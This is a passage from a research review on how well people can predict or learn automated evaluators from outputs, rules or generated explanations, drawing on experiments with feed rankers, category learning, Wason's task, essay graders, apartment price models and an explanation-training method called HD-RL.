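Because of these shortcuts, an automated score could understate or overstate what people would gain from an explanation. If the simulator can already do the evaluator's task, an explanation adds little to its score, though it might teach a good deal to an applicant who can't. If the explanation leaks a label or summarises the passage, the simulator's score rises, though a person might learn nothing about the evaluator. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* leaves open how closely its scores track human readers' performance, and a study covered later compares human and model simulators directly.

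The problem is likely to be worse for evaluators of text than for most models. A language model asked to predict an essay scorer's verdict can just mark the essay, and if the scorer is also a language model, the two may share biases that people lack. The predicting model would then predict the scorer's odd verdicts without any explanation, although a human reader would still need one.

A convincing test of RewardExplainer would have people predict the reward model's choices on new pairs, before and after reading explanations of other pairs. A control group would read explanations of a different reward model's choices. Pairs on which the reward model agrees with people would be less useful, because readers can already predict those verdicts by following their own taste. Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases that a model gets wrong. If the reward model departed from human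 preferences on half the pairs, readers would start near 50% accuracy, which would leave room for improvement if the explanations conveyed the model's real standard.

He and colleagues ran no such test, so their results support a claim about faithfulness but not about human understanding. The same is true of Jiang and colleagues' attribute edits. In later experiments, people did see generated explanations, including some from a model trained on human decisions.

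## Experiments in which people learn an evaluator from its outputs

Most people who face a learned evaluator receive neither its rule nor an explanation. They see which posts reach the top of a feed, or whose applications succeed, and have to work out the rule from those results. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) measured how well people do this. They showed 1,250 people in the United States a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, then asked them to predict how the same algorithm would rank posts they hadn't seen. This is forward simulation in which people learn about the algorithm only from its outputs.

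### Twenty-five ways to rank a feed

Each participant saw one algorithm, and about 50 participants saw each. The feed began with six posts from the top eighth of the ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and people could add more. Every post showed its text, date, likes, replies, retweets and views. After studying the feed for at least a minute, participants answered ten practice questions about which of two new posts ranked higher, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then answered 30 test questions without feedback and earned a 10-cent bonus for each right answer after the first 15.

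The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that people would predict an algorithm's behaviour better if it was available, compact and aligned than if it failed any of these conditions. An algorithm is available if the idea behind it comes easily to mind in that setting, as likes do on social media. It is compact if its behaviour forms a single idea, even one that combines several measurements, as many people combine likes, views and retweets into "engagement". It is aligned if it applies the idea as the person would. A ranking by humour is not aligned if the person finds different things funny or if the model producing it often makes mistakes.

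None of these conditions concerns how complicated the computation is.

| How the algorithm ranked posts | Condition it failed | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | None | About 80% or more |
| Severe toxicity, scored by a content moderation model | None | About 80% or more |
| Writing quality, scored by GPT-4o | None | About 80% or more |
| Most first-person pronouns | Available | Within 10 points of guessing |
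| Highest share of commas in the punctuation | Available | Within 10 points of guessing |
| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Compact | Within 10 points of guessing |
| Most likes, with some posts' ranks swapped at random | Aligned | Just over 60% |

People's predictions were correct 85% of the time on average for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54% of the time for the other 20. Guessing would give 50%. The two groups did not overlap, as accuracy was 79.6% for the hardest of the five and 61.6% for the easiest of the other 20. Meeting only one or two conditions had no detectable benefit, but the combination of all three multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 6.2.

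So an evaluator can be simple but hard to predict. Hardly anyone worked out the rule that counted commas, though it takes only a few lines of code and anyone who knew it could apply it by hand. GPT-4o's ratings of writing quality come from a very large neural network, but people predicted them well because their own idea of good writing is similar.

The main difficulty was thinking of the right rule. Two researchers compared each participant's written theory with the real algorithm. People whose theory matched it completely got 97.5% of the test questions right, and those with a close match got 90%. But only 133 of the 1,250 participants came that close, and 125 of them had one of the five predictable algorithms. Participants mostly guessed that the algorithm rewarded what feeds usually reward. When engagement played no part in the ranking, 44% of participants still thought it did. By the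 counting bound, ten practice answers can separate up to 1,024 candidate rules, so many people probably had enough data but never considered the right rule.

Participants often made their theories vaguer when practice answers contradicted them. More than 50 described adding features after getting a question wrong. One began with the time of posting, then added engagement, then thought that political content might matter too. Theories like this rarely specified how the features combined, so almost any ranking could fit them.

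### Right predictions from wrong theories

Some participants predicted well with a wrong theory. Posts with many likes also have many retweets, so someone who thought the likes algorithm counted retweets would have ranked every test pair correctly. One participant ranked the shorter post higher and got 87% right, although her algorithm used only likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns, were nearly perfect because they gave posts that were 15 to 17 days old a lower rank. Altogether, 8% of participants got at least 80% right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm.

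These theories would fail a counterfactual test, even though they pass a forward simulation test. If the woman who relied on length had shortened a post without changing its likes, retweets or views, its rank would have stayed the same. An applicant with a theory like hers could predict other people's results and still waste effort changing the wrong part of their own application. Popowski and colleagues did not test this, since their participants only observed outputs and did not submit posts.

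The test was also easier than what most people face. Every question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth. Applicants more often need to know about cases near the pass mark, where small differences decide the result and a model's judgement of quality is more likely to differ from theirs. Their accuracy would probably be lower than 85%.

The gap between 85% and 54% overstates the evidence that all three conditions are necessary. The researchers made some algorithms unaligned by swapping ranks at random, so even a person who knew the rule would have got some of those pairs wrong. An earlier version of the study also included an algorithm that divided likes by views. People predicted it significantly better than chance, although the theory implied they would fail because it wasn't compact. Many had used other rules that happened to correlate with its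 rankings, and their accuracy fell when the researchers chose posts without those correlations. The final study left that algorithm out. Outside an experiment, nobody removes such correlations, so people may often predict an evaluator better than the three conditions imply, until the correlations change.

### Rules that are hard to learn even when nothing is hidden

Psychologists have found that some rules are hard to learn even when there are only three clues and everyone can see them, so the number of possible clues in the feed may not fully explain why people failed with it. In 1961 Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins asked people to sort eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three features, each with two possible values, such as a square or a triangular shape. The resulting categories fall into only six basic types, which *Comparing methods of category learning* describes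 as among the simplest that aren't trivial.

*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* repeated this experiment online. In its final version, 200 people each tried to learn one of four types. They saw one object at a time, chose a group, and found out whether they were right. They counted as having learned the rule once they completed two blocks of 16 answers in a row without a mistake.

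| Type | Objects that belong to the first group | People who learned the rule |
|---|---|---|
| I | Those with one particular feature | 100% |
| II | Those with both of two features, or neither | 73.1% |
| IV | Those with at least two of three features | 56.4% |
| VI | Those with exactly one of three features, or all three | 44.8% |

A person with perfect memory would need to see each object only once. Participants had ten blocks, enough to see each object about 20 times, but more than half of those learning Type VI still failed.

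Type IV is the most relevant to evaluators because it is a small scoring system, with three criteria worth one point each and a pass mark of two. There is no noise and all the criteria are visible, but 44% of people didn't learn it from feedback on individual cases. The funding formula from the first section has the same form, but its weights are unequal and applicants can't see the scores.

One of the 25 algorithms in the feed study used a rule like Type II. It put posts first if they were well written and had more than the median number of likes, or badly written and had fewer. Most people can learn such a rule when they have only three features to consider, but participants had to find the two relevant features among the many in the feed, and they did little better than guessing.

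The type of rule also makes a large difference to how long the same person takes to learn. In *Concurrent Dynamics of Category Learning and Metacognitive Judgments*, 35 people each learned three types of category of increasing difficulty. They needed an average of 4.4 blocks for the first, 11.3 for the second and 15.7 for the third. The type of category accounted for 87% of the variation in learning time after allowing for consistent differences between people (partial eta squared = 0.87).

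In an earlier round of the online experiment, error rates did not differ significantly between a group paid $0.75 and a group paid up to $4.50. Clearer instructions seemed to matter more. Some participants had believed that the rule changed from one block to the next, so the researchers added a quiz on the instructions that everyone had to pass. The results were then closer to laboratory results, although the researchers had changed the objects at the same time. A real applicant has no such quiz and often can't know whether the evaluator has changed since the last attempt.

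### Testing one's own guesses

Participants in these experiments couldn't choose which cases to learn from, but they can in a task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. The experimenter has a rule for sequences of three numbers and gives 2-4-6 as an example that fits. Participants propose other sequences, hear whether each one fits, and announce the rule when they think they know it. The rule is that the numbers increase. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reports that only about 20% of people get the rule right on their first announcement.

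People usually go wrong by testing only sequences that fit their guess. Someone who suspects "even numbers that go up by two" proposes 4-6-8 and 12-14-16, and is told that both fit the rule. But every sequence that fits this guess also fits the real rule, which is broader, so these tests can't expose the error. Proposing 1-2-10 would expose it, because that sequence fits the real rule but not the guess. Testing cases that should succeed works well in many other situations, including when the real rule is narrower than the guess, but Wason designed the task so that this strategy would fail.

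Applicants can make the same mistake. Suppose a funder requires only a budget table, but an applicant believes it also requires a risk register. Every application with both will pass, so the applicant will keep writing risk registers. To discover the mistake, they would have to leave the register out and risk rejection. Removing one criterion at a time, the method from the theory section, uses only tests like this. It is logically efficient, but people rarely choose it unprompted, and each test with a real application could lose the applicant the funding.

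Branchini and colleagues tried to teach people a better strategy. They divided 180 people into three groups of 60 and gave each person three chances to announce the rule. The first group had no training. The second learned to list the properties of 2-4-6 and use each one to produce a new sequence. The third learned to list the properties, write down the opposite of each, and use the opposites to produce new sequences. In the first group, 36.7% found the rule, compared with 38.3% in the second and 78.3% in the third.

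The group that used opposites did this well despite running fewer tests before each announcement than the untrained group. It proposed more descending sequences, such as 6-4-2, and proposed them earlier. The method suits this task because "increasing" has an obvious opposite. It may be less useful with an essay scorer, since a writer who suspects that the scorer rewards nuance would have trouble producing the exact opposite of nuance without changing much else in the essay.

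A well-chosen example that fails the rule can help just as much. In experiments by Gale and Ball, which Branchini and colleagues describe, participants looked for two rules, one for increasing sequences and one for all others. They got 2-4-6 as an example of the first and another sequence as an example of the second. About 75% succeeded when that sequence was 6-4-2, about 34% when it was 9-8-1, and about 20% when it was 4-4-4. The most helpful sequence, 6-4-2, differs from 2-4-6 only in direction. Similarly, each rejected application in Goldman and Kearns's teaching sequences lacks only one requirement. An operator that wanted to teach its standard could therefore publish pairs of similar applications, one accepted and one rejected.

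### Feedback from an inconsistent judge

Wason's experimenter always gives correct feedback. To study less reliable feedback, psychologists use multiple-cue probability learning, which *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* describes. People predict an outcome from several partly reliable clues and hear after each prediction whether they were right. A version in *Do autistic individuals show atypical performance in probabilistic learning?* closely resembles learning an evaluator. Participants predict whether an art critic will give a picture a high or a low rating, based on its background colour, its orientation, and the colour and number of its dots. There are 16 different combinations of these features, each with its own probability of a high rating.

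For the clearer pictures, this probability is between 0.8 and 0.9 or between 0.1 and 0.2. Even someone who has learned everything there is to know will be wrong about these pictures 10% to 20% of the time, and about the most ambiguous ones 40% to 50% of the time. Because the feedback doesn't show whether a wrong prediction came from a bad theory or from chance, people may abandon a good theory after being told they were wrong. Feedback on the clues themselves, such as how much the background colour counts, would avoid this problem.

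More detailed feedback on the outcome isn't always better, though. *What is the airspeed velocity of an unladen swallow?* summarises experiments that compared two ways of learning to estimate a quantity. In one, people saw two items, chose the one with the higher value, and were told only whether they were right. In the other, they saw one item at a time and learned its exact value. People who learned by comparing items relied more on rules and made more accurate estimates for new items. After three experiments, Trippas and Pachur proposed that this may be because exact values let people memorise examples, whereas comparisons push them to work out what gives one item a higher value than another.

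The counting bound would not have predicted this result, because it assumes a learner who uses all the information in an exact value. The result could mean that an applicant would sometimes find it more useful to hear which of two drafts did better than to see a score of 58, but the participants in these experiments were not learning a trained evaluator.

### A meter that answered at random

People may also find a standard where none exists. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved up or down. The web page described it as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, it moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slight drift in one direction.

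The median rating for accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many people called the meter accurate as inaccurate. Several had tested it, including one who typed "father" and "trust", saw the meter rise both times, and concluded that it associated family and trust with good feelings. If each word is about equally likely to move the meter up or down, the meter will move as expected for two words in a row about a quarter of the time.

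When the meter seemed wrong, people made excuses for it that could have explained away any result. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Others suggested that it had detected how they really felt, even though their writing gave a different impression.

The sample was tiny, and Springer and colleagues adjusted the system between the first four participants to make it more convincing. Still, many participants rated the meter as accurate, even though they could hardly have predicted its next move better than chance except by noticing the drift.

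### Seeing which words count

Springer and Whittaker then built an E-meter that worked. It used a weighted sum of 600 words, fitted to 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. It wasn't very accurate, with an average error of about 16 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One version showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each word according to its effect, from green for positive to red for negative, which showed almost all of how the model worked. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) compared the two versions.

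In the first study, 12 students thought aloud as they used the meter. Only half of those who saw just the gauge formed an accurate idea of how it worked. One of the others wondered whether it was responding to "tone in my voice". Seeing the coloured words usually cleared up the confusion. A student who had called the meter uninterpretable realised that it scored each word separately and ignored context, so "my best friend getting arrested" gained credit for "best friend".

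For some people the colours had the opposite effect. The student whose remark gave the paper its title had assumed that the meter compared the numbers of positive and negative words. That was close to the truth, but the colours of particular words didn't fit the theory, and the student began to doubt all of it.

A second study, with 41 people online, examined these reactions by measuring how far the meter's overall rating differed from the writer's own and how accurate the writer thought the meter was. Among people who saw only the gauge, perceived accuracy fell steadily as the difference grew, with a correlation of −0.90. Among those who also saw the colours, the correlation was −0.18 and not statistically significant. According to the fitted model, the colours lowered perceived accuracy by about 1.4 points out of 7 when the meter agreed with the writer, and raised it when the two differed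 by more than about 1.3 points. With the colours, people who already thought the meter was right noticed its mistakes, such as counting "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled", while people who thought it was wrong could at least see how it arrived at its rating.

No participant in either study had to predict a rating, so the studies can't show whether the colours improved understanding. The colours probably helped some of the people whose confidence fell. Someone who has seen the meter count "not thrilled" as positive thinks less of it, but can now predict how it will rate "not happy". An operator that judged its feedback by users' confidence might remove the details that help them most.

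### What finer feedback adds

Feedback can also address how people work rather than the result. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* tested this with an automated tutor and a task in which people planned a three-step route. One group got feedback on how they planned, another got feedback on their moves, such as "You should have gone left", and a third practised without feedback. The type of feedback had a significant effect on later scores (H = 9.71, p = 0.008), and feedback on planning worked best. But the group without feedback scored 77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, so feedback could have added at most 23 points.

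For written work, the closest comparison is Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*. They asked 48 university students to revise short argumentative essays that GPT-4.1 scored out of 100. Each student received one of three kinds of feedback:

- an overall score and a general comment
- a rubric with a score and a written description of each level for content, organisation, vocabulary and language use
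- the same rubric, with reasons on request for why a criterion got its score and why it didn't get a higher one, and suggested edits that would reach a chosen level

The overall score is a weighted sum. In an example with four criteria, the weights are 25, 20, 30 and 25, and an essay reaches levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, so it scores (75 + 40 + 90 + 75) / 5 = 56. Moving up one level on the third criterion would add 6 points, and a writer can work out in this way which improvement would raise the score most.

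Students revised one essay without help, then two with the feedback they received, then another without help. The unaided revisions let Bai and colleagues see whether the students had learned anything that lasted beyond the feedback.

| Feedback | Points gained per essay with feedback | Increase in points gained without help |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score and comment | 16.2 | 4.2 |
| Rubric with scores | 23.8 | 6.3 |
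| Rubric with reasons and suggested edits | 30.8 | 9.7 |

The most detailed feedback clearly beat the overall score on both measures, but its advantage over the plain rubric is less certain. Bai and colleagues also scored the essays with a judge that had no rubric. The difference in aided gains was significant only on that judge's scores, and the difference in unaided gains was significant only on the scores from the judge with the rubric. Every group received some feedback, so some of the 4.2 points could come from practice.

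Students' remarks suggest why scores alone frustrated them. One who got only the overall score and comment said that both barely changed after revisions. Another, who had the plain rubric, hardly used it because phrases like "loose organization" were too general. The suggested edits were more specific, but they tended to make essays longer without adding content.

### Better essays and better predictions

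Much of the gain with suggested edits may come from the editing model's skill instead of the student's, since a student could accept an edit without knowing why it raised the score. The 9.7 points are better evidence of learning because students revised those essays alone. That gain also probably reflects better writing and not just gaming. Two English tutors who didn't know which feedback each student had received rated 96 of the essays, and their total scores agreed closely with the rubric judge's (weighted kappa 0.88). Agreement on single criteria was lower, ranging from 0.53 for content to 0.73 for language use.

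That agreement makes it harder to tell what the students learned about the evaluator. If a judge scores essays much as tutors do, anyone who becomes a better writer will get higher scores, whether or not they know anything about that judge. The planning tutor has the same limitation, because it taught people to plan well, not to predict the tutor. Conversely, someone who understands that the E-meter ignores the word "not" can predict it better, but has learned nothing about expressing their feelings.

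Bai and colleagues suggest that seeing the evaluation's logic helps writers anticipate how it will judge their drafts, but they didn't test this. They could have asked students to predict each criterion's score before pressing the button that revealed it. As with reward models, the most informative cases would be those where the judge and people disagreed. The later section on field evidence describes studies that followed students as they repeatedly resubmitted work to automated graders.

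## Experiments in which people are given the evaluator's rule

In the feed study, few people worked out an unfamiliar ranking rule from its outputs, but those who did could predict new rankings almost perfectly. If an operator told people its rule, they would not have to work it out, but they would still have to understand it and apply it correctly. Researchers have tested whether people can do this with rules for an invented chemistry, a board game, a sorting task and apartment prices.

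### A rule that students could use but not find

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first experiment to show that a rule learned by a machine can teach people more than they learn by studying the examples. The participants were 43 cognitive science students who already knew some logic and the programming language Prolog. They had to learn when a pair of substances in an invented chemistry counts as "exothermic". The concept had the same structure as "grandparent". A grandparent is the mother or father of a person's mother or father, so the rule takes four lines. The program Metagol learned those lines from examples.

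Twenty-two students first studied the same examples on their own. Thirteen tried to write down the rule, and only one got it right. The researchers left that student out of the scores. The group then answered seven questions, read Metagol's rule, and answered seven more of the same kind. The other 21 students did an unrelated task and then went straight to the rule.

| Group | Mean score out of 7 from examples alone | Mean score out of 7 with the rule |
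|---|---|---|
| Examples first, then the rule (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Rule straight away (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

Comparing the two groups gives an E, the measure from the first section, of (4.33 − 1.76) / 7 = 0.37. The students who took both tests gained 0.50, but some of that may come from practice. Both figures probably overstate how much the rule helped. Five of the seven questions had a yes-or-no answer, so guessing should have earned 2.5 points on those alone. Compared with guessing, the students who got the rule straight away would have gained at most 0.26. Even with only four lines to follow, students trained in logic got 25% to 38% of the questions wrong.

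In an earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, 78 students applied four rules about family relations, and the results suggest that length isn't the only thing that makes a rule hard to apply. Written out in full, "great-grandparent" takes eight lines and "ancestor" takes four. But the rule for "ancestor" refers to itself, since an ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Students who gave these rules the wrong everyday name averaged 5.78 out of 7 on "great-grandparent" and 3.08 on "ancestor". Those who gave the right name averaged 6.76 and 5.75. "Ancestor" always came last, so tiredness may have played a part. It is also unclear whether recognising a familiar idea helps people apply a rule, or whether being able to follow a rule helps them name it.

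A rule's layout can also affect how much work it takes to apply. Muggleton and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues that compared decision lists, where each rule applies only if every rule above it fails, with decision sets, where each rule applies independently of the others. People who read decision sets described the model's criteria three times as accurately as people who read decision lists, and took less time. In an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people answered more accurately and quickly with a decision table than with the other formats tested.

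### A rule that made players worse

The computer scientist Lun Ai tested whether machine-learned rules for winning a game help people play it. Three trials with noughts and crosses showed no consistent benefit, partly because many adults already played it well. Ai therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players claim nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Every position corresponds to one in noughts and crosses, but players are less likely to recognise the game.

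A program learned separate rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. They are easiest to state for noughts and crosses, where a pair means two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that leaves two pairs for the player and none for the opponent.
- To win in three, make a move that creates exactly one pair, such that the opponent's reply leaves the player with no pairs but in a position to use the two-move rule.

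Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then chose moves in rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was right. One group also saw text and pictures that applied the program's rule to both moves. Ai compared 29 online participants from each group, all of whom had scored close to average before training.

The group that saw the two-move rule did better afterwards than the group that studied alone (p = 0.028). The one-move rule made no difference. The three-move rule made the group that saw it perform worse (p = 0.005), although both groups had started at the same level. A small sample of students showed no significant effects.

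Some participants also described the strategy behind their moves. None of the 86 descriptions of three-move wins met Ai's standard for a good answer, which required all the rule's conditions in the right order. Online participants rarely mentioned more than one condition, and students rarely more than two. Someone who remembers only "make a pair" could make one that the opponent blocks while building a threat, so part of the rule is a worse guide than the whole, and perhaps worse than the person's own judgement.

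### Short enough to take in, cheap enough to apply

Ai explains these results with two limits, which together form a "cognitive window". The first concerns how much rule a person can take in. Ai measures this by the number of different rules of the same length that someone could build from the same parts:

$$m^{n}\, p^{(1+j)n}$$

Here n is the number of lines in the rule, p the number of basic ideas it uses, m the number of patterns a line can follow, and j the largest number of conditions in a line. The game has two basic ideas, making a move and counting pairs, and the program used m = 4 and j = 2.

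| Lines | Possible rules | What the number corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | Limit for online participants |
| 4 | 1,048,576 | Limit for students |
| 7 | About 34 billion | Three-move rule |

If a rule exceeds the limit, people learn only fragments of it and do worse than they would have alone. Ai inferred both limits from the descriptions that participants wrote in the same study, so a new experiment would be needed to show whether these limits predict which other rules do harm.

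The second limit is on the effort of applying the rule. Ai adds up the symbols a person has to keep in mind at each step. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board itself. A rule can help only if its total is lower than the total for solving the problem using only the basic rules of the game.

Suppose X holds the top-left and bottom-right corners, O holds the centre and the top-right corner, and it is X's turn. Five squares are empty. Without a rule, X could try all five moves, O's four replies to each, and the three moves X could make after each reply, which makes 60 sequences. With the two-move rule, X only has to look at five positions and count pairs. Taking the bottom-left corner gives X a pair in the left column and another in the bottom row, and it blocks O's only pair. O can stop only one of the two threats, so X wins.

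The one-move rule saves players no effort, because they would check whether a move completes a line anyway. Likewise, a long definition of clarity would save applicants little effort if a funder's model judges clarity much as they do.

### Teaching the parts first

A long rule might be easier to learn in pieces. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this by having people arrange fruits by weight with a balance that compares two at a time. About half the participants first learned merging, which means combining two rows that are already in order. The rest first learned sorting, which means putting a jumbled row in order. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on a machine-learned rule and some didn't. The researchers recruited 124 people online and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were near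 the average, leaving 19 or 20 in each of the four groups.

People who learned merging first were better at sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on scores for either task. Ai and colleagues had expected this for merging, because the machine's rule took as much effort to apply as working out the answer directly. They attribute the benefit of learning merging first to a smaller search. Someone who already knows how to merge can build a sorting rule from three lines and eight known parts, which gives about 8³ = 512 possibilities. Without that knowledge, the rule takes five lines and six parts, which gives about 6⁵ = 7,776.

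Forgetting could also explain part of the difference. Everyone took the sorting test last, so people who learned sorting first had to do all the work on merging in between.

Explanations may have changed how people sorted. Among those who learned merging first and saw explanations, the number who used something like quick sort rose from 7 of 20 in training to 13 in the test. In quick sort, a person picks one fruit, divides the others into those lighter and those heavier than it, and then sorts each pile. Answers produced this way scored 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.73 for the group's other answers. But people can evidently find a better method without being shown a rule. Among those who learned sorting first and saw no explanations, the number who inserted fruits one by one into an ordered row rose from 7 to 18 of 19, and those answers scored 0.88, compared with 0.64 for the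 rest.

### Two visible features or eight

The experiments that come closest to testing an evaluator used a model that prices apartments. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people saw apartments on the Upper West Side of New York, each described by eight features. Some had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight. Some saw the formula, and others saw only the prices it produced. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so only the presentation differed.

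After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what price the model would predict for each new one. They then saw the model's prediction and estimated what the apartment had sold for.

| What people had | Average error in predicting the model | Average error in predicting the sale price |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature model, formula visible | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight-feature model, formula visible | $261,000 | $248,000 |
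| Two-feature model, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight-feature model, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | not tested | $331,000 |

The short formula helped people predict the model's output, but people who saw the long one did worse than those who saw no formula. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same ranking.

Even the best group wasn't calculating prices from the formula. The short formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and it was on the screen while people guessed. The researchers rounded the model's prices to the nearest $100,000, so anyone who did the calculation would have been within $50,000 of the model's price. Participants received a flat $2.50, so they had little reason to do it, and a loan applicant might take more care.

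Some people did learn the formula, though. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's sale price before seeing the model's prediction for it. Those who could see the short formula gave estimates closer to the model's predictions than other participants did. They had apparently learned from earlier apartments roughly how much the model adds for a bathroom.

The long formula may have failed for reasons other than length. It subtracts money for each extra room, to offset overlap with the number of bedrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that this might have looked like a mistake. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite evidence that experts are more willing to accept rules whose conditions point in the expected direction. But that evidence is about acceptance rather than understanding, and no version of the experiment tested an eight-feature formula without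 the subtraction.

### Predicting a mistake and catching it

The researchers also tested whether seeing the formula helps people notice when the model is wrong, using an invented one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment of 726 square feet. The model adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which is far too much for such a small apartment. People with any version of the model priced the apartment higher than people with no model. Among them, those who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who didn't (p = 0.003), so seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the mistake.

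Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the formula corrected the model less than those who did not, as before, but with the warning the two groups did not differ significantly. The third experiment avoided the problem in another way, by having 999 people estimate all the prices before they saw any model or its formula. Those who then saw the formula corrected the mistake about as well as those who did not.

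These results are more discouraging for people who have to check the model than for people whose homes it prices. People who couldn't see the formula apparently assumed that the model would allow for the cramped layout, so they guessed too low a price. The short formula showed that it wouldn't. A seller who wants to predict the model's price is better off with the formula, even if a buyer who relies on that price needs the warning. If understanding a model means being able to predict its output, people can understand it better and still copy its mistakes.

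Being able to predict the model also did not make people rely on it more. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula made final estimates that differed from the model's price by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for people who had the eight-feature model with its formula hidden.

### Rubrics and concept scores

No one appears to have directly replicated these experiments in 2025 or 2026, although a 2025 study covered in the next section extends the work on logic programs to explanations written by language models. No one seems to have published an experiment in which people read a rubric-based evaluator or a concept bottleneck and then predict its verdicts on new cases. The *iRULER* study gave students a rubric but didn't test this.

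The existing results suggest that people can understand a transparent model if it has very few parts, all of them familiar ideas. People improved with two visible features, a two-line game rule and, after training in logic, a four-line definition. They did worse with eight features and a seven-line rule. Nobody has tested between two and eight features in the same way, so it is unclear whether most applicants could use even the funder's three-feature formula.

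The essay grader EssayCBM uses eight concepts, the same as the number of features in the apartment price model that people failed to predict. The apartment study also showed people every feature on screen, whereas a student would first have to guess all eight concept scores. Publishing how the grader combines those scores might therefore do little to help students predict their grades.

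## Experiments in which people read generated explanations

When an evaluator has too many parts for people to learn its rule, the operator can send each person a generated explanation of the verdict they received. RewardExplainer's training checks such explanations only against the evaluator. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents HD-RL, a method that instead rewards a model for explanations that lead people to the right decision.

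### Training on people's decisions

Participants decided whether a person or an AI had written a short post. For the human-written posts, Shu and colleagues took 2,260 from Reddit that predated ChatGPT's release. GPT-5.4 summarised each one, then wrote a new post of about the same length from the summary. Each explanation was a list of two to six hints. Each hint began with "Look for" and pointed to a feature of the post, such as a type of phrase. The hints never stated outright whether the author was a person or an AI.

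The method begins by recording people's decisions when they have hints. Three commercial models wrote the first hints, and 2,452 volunteers used them to make 21,263 decisions about 2,712 posts. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

The researchers then built a simulator of these decisions. They used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to process each post with its hints, and trained five small networks to turn the model's internal representation into the probability that a person would answer "AI". On new posts, the simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions correctly. People often disagreed about the same post and hints, so even a perfect simulator could have reached only about 73%. A version given only the posts reached 60.8%, so the hints evidently affected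 people's answers.

Finally, Qwen wrote eight sets of hints for each post in a separate group, and the simulator estimated the probability q that someone reading each set would answer correctly. The reward was

$$r = \max(1 + \log q,\; -5)$$

A set with q = 0.8 scores 0.78, one with q = 0.5 scores 0.31, and one with q = 0.1 scores −1.30, so the scoring penalises misleading hints much more than it rewards good ones. Training made Qwen more likely to write hints like those that scored above the average for their group of eight. It also penalised long hints and large departures from the original model.

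To test the result, Shu and colleagues randomly assigned 693 people to receive hints from one of four versions of Qwen, each trained with a different reward. The posts were new to both the people and the models.

| What the training rewarded | People's accuracy | On human posts | On AI posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers from simulated human readers (HD-RL) | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Right answers from readers simulated with a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
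| Right answers from the model itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An LLM judge's preference between hints | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

These are statistical estimates that adjust for the difficulty of the posts and for differences between people. HD-RL's lead over each of the other versions is statistically significant.

The other three rewards failed in different ways. The model trained to give right answers identified the author correctly 85.7% of the time in a test, but people who read its hints did little better than guessing. In the second version, Qwen, playing a volunteer, was right 76.4% of the time, so the simulator built on its decisions represented someone much better at identifying authors than a typical person. The LLM judge mostly preferred hints that implied a human author, including for 83.6% of the AI posts.

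Every group received hints, including the first-round volunteers, so the experiment shows that HD-RL's hints were better than the alternatives but can't show that they were better than no hints.

### Teaching people or tipping them off

HD-RL measures whether people make correct decisions about texts, not whether they can predict an evaluator's output. Suppose a university's AI detector wrongly flags a student's essay. HD-RL would reward hints that lead a reader to conclude, correctly, that the student wrote it. If the reader then assumed that the detector's result matched their own conclusion, they would predict that result incorrectly.

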